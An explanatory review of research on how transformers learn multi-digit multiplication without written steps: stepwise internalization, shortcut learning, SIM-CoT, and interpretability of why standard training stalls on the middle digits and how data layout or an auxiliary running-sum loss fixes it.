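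At 11×11, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to zero when training removed the last of the written steps. A version saved partway through training, which still wrote some of the steps, got more than 70% of problems right and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote them all. A different layout of the steps, which added the intermediate products in pairs, did not help. It reached 95% accuracy at 9×9 and also failed at 11×11.

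All these results are in-distribution. Deng and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of digits and tested it only on pairs of numbers of that length.

Deng later put a demonstration online that accepts numbers of up to 20 digits. It uses a single GPT-2 model trained with stepwise internalization on a mixture of lengths. The model isn't restricted to one length, but this doesn't show length generalization, because it is meant for lengths it was trained on. The demonstration checks the digits of one product at a time and doesn't report overall accuracy. Mixing lengths is also a rival method to stepwise internalization, and Deng and colleagues credit it with teaching GPT-2 Small up to 14×14 multiplication without written steps.

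### Does it work beyond multiplication?

Deng and colleagues present stepwise internalization as applicable in principle to any task with written steps. They tested this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The training set had 378,000 problems, most written by GPT-4, with the steps reduced to bare equations.

| Model | Standard training | Stepwise internalization | Written steps |
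|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The method beat standard training in every case but fell well short of written steps. It closed about 60% of the gap between standard training and written steps for GPT-2 Small, about 43% for Mistral 7B, and only 7% for Phi-3. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduced the GPT-2 result almost exactly, at 30.1%. On LLaMA 3.2 1B, however, stepwise internalization scored 19.0%, below the 28.8% for standard training. The paper cites earlier reports that this kind of gradual training makes larger models forget what they already knew.

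These results may well be weaker because each GSM8K word problem needs its own plan, while multiplying numbers of a fixed length takes the same operations in the same order every time. The length of the chain cannot explain the difference, since the steps for a typical GSM8K test problem take 24 tokens, about half as many as for 4×4 multiplication.

An experiment on a simpler task supports this. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-layer GPT-2 trained on short chains of equations such as a=6+2, b=a−3, c=4+b. The model had to give the final value without writing the intermediate results. When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, it solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in training, along with 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Lin and colleagues replaced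 parts of its internal activations with those from slightly different problems, and the effects showed that it was computing one result after another.

A model trained with the equations in shuffled order got only about 40% of five-step problems right. It had learned to string the numbers together, as in 6+2−3+4=9, which works as long as no variable comes after a minus sign. If the second equation is b=3−a, both the 6 and the 2 have to be subtracted, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On five-step problems in calculation order, the model got 92% right when no variable was subtracted and 3% when four were. When GPT-4o answered three-step problems directly, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two.

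Lin and colleagues did not use stepwise internalization, so their result is not evidence that Deng's multiplication models rely on shortcuts. Multiplication with digits in fixed positions resembles the fixed-order case, in which the model did work step by step. Shortcuts are a greater concern in word problems, where the order varies and a model can get many answers right without the intended reasoning.

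One response is to check each hidden step during training. Wei, Liu and colleagues built on Coconut, a method in which the model replaces written steps with a few hidden vectors and feeds each one back in as if it were the next token. Coconut trains these vectors using only the final answer. Wei, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 12.5% when they raised the number of hidden steps from four to five. The vectors had become nearly alike. They mostly encoded numbers and had lost the plus and minus signs.

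SIM-CoT adds a second network, a decoder, that writes out each step from the matching hidden vector alone. The decoder's errors also train the main model, which pushes each vector to encode its own step. After training, the model can answer without the decoder, so answering takes no extra computation, but the decoder can still translate the vectors into readable steps so people can inspect them.

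With SIM-CoT, GPT-2 scored 44.8% on word problems, compared with 36.6% for Coconut alone and 42.7% for written steps. It used about 12 tokens per problem, including hidden steps, while written steps took about 28 and stepwise internalization about 2. SIM-CoT did not beat written steps on larger models. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, it was added to a different hidden-step method and scored 64.1%, against 71.7% for written steps. A model that just strings numbers together would have no intermediate values for the decoder to write out, so SIM-CoT should discourage that shortcut. However, Wei, Liu and colleagues tested it on word problems, not on shuffled equations.

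### Large models without a calculator

In 2024, Deng and colleagues compared their small multiplication models with GPT-4, which solved 4% of 4×4-digit problems and no 5×5 problems when it answered directly. When it wrote out the steps, it solved 44% of 5×5 problems and no 9×9 problems, though all of these scores are now out of date.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight large models 500 multiplication problems each and told them not to use tools. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5 wrote about 8,700 tokens per problem and got 97.8% exactly right. With minimal reasoning, it wrote 21 tokens per problem and got 14.2% right. Longer reasoning did not always mean higher accuracy across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote nearly 12,000 tokens per problem and scored 42.2%, while the open model GPT OSS 120B wrote about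 1,800 and scored 87.2%.

These figures are not directly comparable with Deng's because the tested numbers had up to 15 significant digits, varied in length and often included decimals. Kreitner and colleagues also could not rule out that the closed models used a hidden calculator, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

Some newer models no longer need written steps to multiply shorter numbers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 problems in 4×4 multiplication with reasoning switched off. Each prompt included ten solved examples that showed only the answers. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3%, GPT-5.5 98.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% and GPT-5.2 only 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a ranking, because they could not control how each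 provider ran its model. They also could not start the replies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 themselves to force an immediate answer, which may have skewed those two results.

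## Why standard training fails at multiplication

Stepwise internalization (ICoT) and standard training end on identical examples but produce networks with very different abilities. To find out why, Bai and colleagues compared the internals of two networks that differed only in their training. They used 4×4-digit multiplication, the simplest version on which ICoT worked and standard training failed. Each network was a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer, the smallest design that could learn the task with ICoT.

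Both networks started from random parameters and trained on the same 80,800 problems. After 13 epochs, the network trained with implicit chain of thought (ICoT) solved all 1,000 test problems. The one trained the standard way solved about 1%, though it got about 81% of individual digits right, and neither score had changed after 60 epochs. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, so the small one didn't fail simply because it lacked capacity.

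### What each answer digit depends on

The running sum for an answer digit is the sum of the partial products in its column plus the incoming carry. Number the columns from 0 at the ones place, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two inputs. Then, for column k:

running sum ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

answer digit cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

outgoing carry rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

For 8331×5015 = 41779965, the columns work out as follows:

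| Answer digit, from the right | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 3×5 + 1×1 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3rd | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4th | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5th | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6th | 8×0 + 3×5 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7th | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8th | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first digit depends on only two of the eight input digits, while the fourth depends on all eight because its column contains four partial products. The fourth also depends on a carry from the columns before it. The last digit depends on carries too, but a rough estimate is usually enough to find it. If the inputs start with 8 and 5, for example, 8×5=40 suggests that the last digit is 4. This kind of estimate doesn't work for the digits in between.

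The digits already written help less than they do in addition. The third and fourth digits here are both 9, but one comes from 19 and carries 1, while the other comes from 49 and carries 4. To get the next digit right, the network needs the whole running sum, which appears nowhere in the text.

### How the successful network multiplies

Bai and colleagues first tested which input digits affect which answer digits. They replaced one input digit at random and measured the change in the network's scores for each answer digit, using 1,000 problems for each pair of input and answer digits. An input digit can only affect the answer digit in its own place and those further left, and it should matter most in the columns that contain its partial products. The ICoT network showed this pattern. In the network with standard training, the middle answer digits did not depend on the earlier input digits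 as they should.

They then trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The probes estimated the running sum just before the network produced each of the third to seventh answer digits, and they were much more accurate on the ICoT network. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so this result would be weak evidence without the digit swaps.

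The attention patterns suggest how the network computes the running sum. In the first layer, each head attends to just two digits, one from each number, and their product is stored in the current token's hidden state. Later, second-layer heads attend to the tokens that hold the products needed for the sum.

The network receives 8331×5015 in reversed format, as 1338 and 5105. The third answer digit depends on three products (3×5, 3×1 and 1×0) and the carry from the previous column. At the first 5 of 5105, first-layer heads attend to that 5 and to the second 3 of 1338, the digits for 3×5. At the 0 two places later, one head attends to the digits for 3×1 and another to those for 1×0. At the token for the first answer digit, the heads collect the previous column's two products, 3×5 and 1×1, which the carry depends on. When the network is about to write the third digit, two second-layer heads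 attend to these tokens and a few others.

A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors rather than the digits' product. Each pair of digits gives a different point in space, so later parts of the network can work out the product from it. Bai and colleagues describe the set of these points as a Minkowski sum, the set formed by adding every vector in one group to every vector in another. Their account is partial. It rests mainly on attention averaged over 1,000 problems, which shows the digits each head combines but not every calculation that follows.

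The network also represents the digits 0 to 9 with waves that repeat every 10, 5 or 2 steps. In a three-dimensional plot of its final hidden states, the digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Five such waves and a constant account for 99% of the variation in the final hidden states, compared with about 56% expected for ten random values.

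### Where standard training gets stuck

Under standard training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost one. It later learned the third digit from the right, but never the fourth to seventh. By then these four digits were the only remaining source of error, so every parameter update was based on them, but the error stayed level. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had reached a local optimum, a setting of the parameters that no small change improves. The 12-layer network stalled in the same way.

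The seventh digit's column contains a single partial product, which is easy to compute, but computing the digit also requires the exact carry from the columns the network had failed to learn.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in the middle digits of 5×5 products. A one-layer network that wrote the highest digit first always got the ones digit right and got the leading digit right 91.3% of the time. It got each of the four middle digits right about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

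They also fixed some digits of the second number at zero. To multiply by a number like 70004, the network has to add the first number's products with 7 and with 4, which overlap only in the fifth and sixth digits of the answer, counting from the right. Accuracy was 28.6% and 40.2% on those two digits and at least 85% on all the others. The network could therefore use both the 7 and the 4 despite the distance between them in the text, but it often failed where it had to add their products.

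A tiny language model in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication despite writing out intermediate steps. For 983×43, it correctly wrote all six products (36000, 2700, 3200, 240, 120 and 9). The format then required it to add them in one step, and it answered 43992 instead of 42269.

Learning the outer digits first does not in itself mean that a model is failing. The transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained to multiply a long number by a single digit also learned the digits at both ends first, but they went on to learn the middle ones. With a one-digit multiplier, no column has more than one partial product.

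### Supplying the running sum

If the network fails because it never learns to compute the running sum, then training it to do so should help. Bai and colleagues added an auxiliary loss, an extra training target alongside next-token prediction. They attached a linear readout to two of the second-layer heads and trained it to predict the running sum at each of the eight answer digits. If zₖ is a readout's prediction for column k, the total loss is

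L = L(next token) + λ × average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²,

where the average covers the eight digits and the two heads, and λ sets the weight of the extra target.

With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without written steps at any stage. It still learned the outer digits first, but then continued inwards and learned the sixth digit last. Its attention patterns resembled those of the ICoT network, but it also had a single head that attended to all the digits needed for the current answer digit at once.

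This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because the same small network succeeded once it was trained to compute the missing running sum. Other changes might also have helped. The method still depends on intermediate results, since someone has to calculate the running sums for the training data, even though the network never sees them as text. Bai and colleagues concede that the extra target is specific to multiplication, and leave a general remedy to later work.

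### Networks that learned without this help

According to an article from the University of Chicago, where two of the researchers work, a network under standard training cannot escape the local optimum however long it trains or however large it is. Several other experiments, described below, contradict this stronger claim. All the networks in them learned from problems and answers only.

| | Network | Training problems | Lengths in training | Accuracy |
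|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 or 12 layers, random start | 80,800 | 4×4 only | about 1% on 4×4 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, already trained on text | 808,000 | 4×4 only | 29% on 4×4 |
| *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) | 6 layers, random start | 1,000,000 | up to 4 digits, zero-padded | 78–89% |
| Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | GPT-2 Small design, random start | 300,000 | 1 to 5 digits, zero-padded | 100% on 4×4 and 5×5 |

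Deng's network was trained on text first and then on ten times as many problems as Bai's, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of these advantages. But earlier training on text isn't necessary, because the last two networks did much better from a random start. The number of problems doesn't explain everything either, since Shen and colleagues used fewer than Deng. However, they trained for much longer, with 90 million examples over 300 epochs, counting repeats, against fewer than 5 million in Bai's 60-epoch run.

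Larger models can also do better. Deng and colleagues list results for MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic. Its accuracy on 5×5-digit problems without written steps rose from 56% with 100 million parameters to 90% with 2 billion.

The work of Shen and colleagues stands out most for how they chose and laid out the problems. They drew the length of each number at random, so the training data contained many easy problems. They also padded the inputs with zeros to a fixed length and reversed the answer. On 5×5 problems, accuracy was 1% with the plain format, 2% with reversal alone, 59% with padding alone, and 100% with both. With numbers of up to 15 digits, the same method reached at least 99% on everything up to 12×12 and 84% on 15×15. It did poorly when the maximum was 20 digits. As in Deng's experiments, these tests were in-distribution.

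Padding numbers with zeros lets the network apply what it learns from easy problems to hard ones. In 73866×00003, every digit is in the same position as in a full 5×5 problem, but each column has only one nonzero partial product. The running sum is one product plus a carry, and the network can learn this case before it has to add several products.

In a test with numbers of up to 10 digits, Shen and colleagues found that the network needed one-digit numbers in its training data to learn longer multiplication. They kept the padding and the reversed answers but made one-digit numbers rarer. When one-digit numbers were 0.4 times as likely as any other length, accuracy on 10×10-digit problems was 97%. At 0.2 times, it was 0%, though accuracy on 5×5-digit problems was still 97%. With no one-digit numbers, accuracy was 0% on 5×5-digit problems and only 63% on 2×2-digit problems. Bai's training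 data contained no one-digit numbers, so his standard-trained network had no such easy problems to learn from.

Another of their experiments comes close to supplying an intermediate step. Without padding, they shortened the second number to its last digit in a third of the training problems, which gave 17% accuracy on 5×5. They then kept the second number whole in those problems and used a new sign to mean "multiply by the last digit only". Accuracy rose to 98%, although the answers to these problems hadn't changed. Showing the first step of a hard problem next to the whole problem helped the network more than showing a separate easy one. But with numbers of up to six digits, both versions scored 0% on 6×6.

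*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar combination on 5×5 problems, reversing the answer's digits, adding layers, and including more problems in which the second number had at most one nonzero digit.

| Changes to the one-layer network | Accuracy on 5×5 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reversed answer | 0% |
| More easy problems | 0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
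| More layers, reversed answer | 8.7% |
| More layers, more easy problems | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Depth gives the network room for intermediate results, but it helped little until the training data included easy problems. But too many easy problems lowered accuracy. In reversed format, accuracy rose from 33.6% with two layers to 97.4% with four, but only to 99.9% with twelve.

These figures need some caution. The stated training run is only 2,000 updates of 64 problems each, or 128,000 problems, far fewer than the 90 million in Shen's. The 2026 paper by the same lead author also attributes the 99.9% to depth and reversal alone, but that combination scored 8.7% in the 2024 paper. The 2026 scores match those of the 12-layer networks in the earlier paper, so the later table probably fails to mention the easy problems. Shen's results are firmer evidence that easy problems matter, since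 they include a test of what happens when those problems are removed.

These experiments narrow Bai's conclusion without overturning it. Standard training stalls on the middle digits when every problem is full-length, but the stall depends on the training data as well as the network and the loss. A suitable mixture of problems can overcome it without running sums or written steps.

### Is the difficulty in the layout?

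Bai and colleagues call the underlying problem long-range dependency, meaning that an answer digit depends on tokens far away in the text. Wei attributes this distance to the layout, and calls a long-range dependency a "mirage" if a different combination of layout and network would remove it and give a simpler rule that works on longer numbers.

The proposed alternative, Wei's 321-parameter network for binary numbers, is a cellular automaton. It updates every cell of a grid by the same rule, based only on the cell and its neighbours. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. At each step, the cells' contents move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up and pass on carries.

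For 5×7, or 101×111 in binary, the sums that build up in the first column are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the ones place. Carrying turns them into 100011, which is 35. The number of steps grows with input length, reaching 4,106 for 4,096-bit inputs, but an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes.

This shows convincingly that multiplication can be local, but it leaves less for the network to learn. The grid already contains every partial product, and each one's position determines its column, so the network doesn't have to choose which digits to pair, as the first layer of Bai's ICoT network does. It also trains on the correct result of each step, with examples drawn from random stages of the calculation. And the numbers are binary, so each partial product is 0 or 1. Wei accepts that decimal numbers, whose partial products can reach 81, may need a more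 elaborate encoding, but argues that the steps would still be local.

The two accounts also disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei agrees that the dependency is real for a transformer reading digits in a line, which is the only case Bai and colleagues studied. Changing the layout is not enough for a transformer, since the ones Wei tested failed on longer numbers even with the grid. Shen's networks read the digits in a line and still learned to multiply numbers of the lengths they had trained on.
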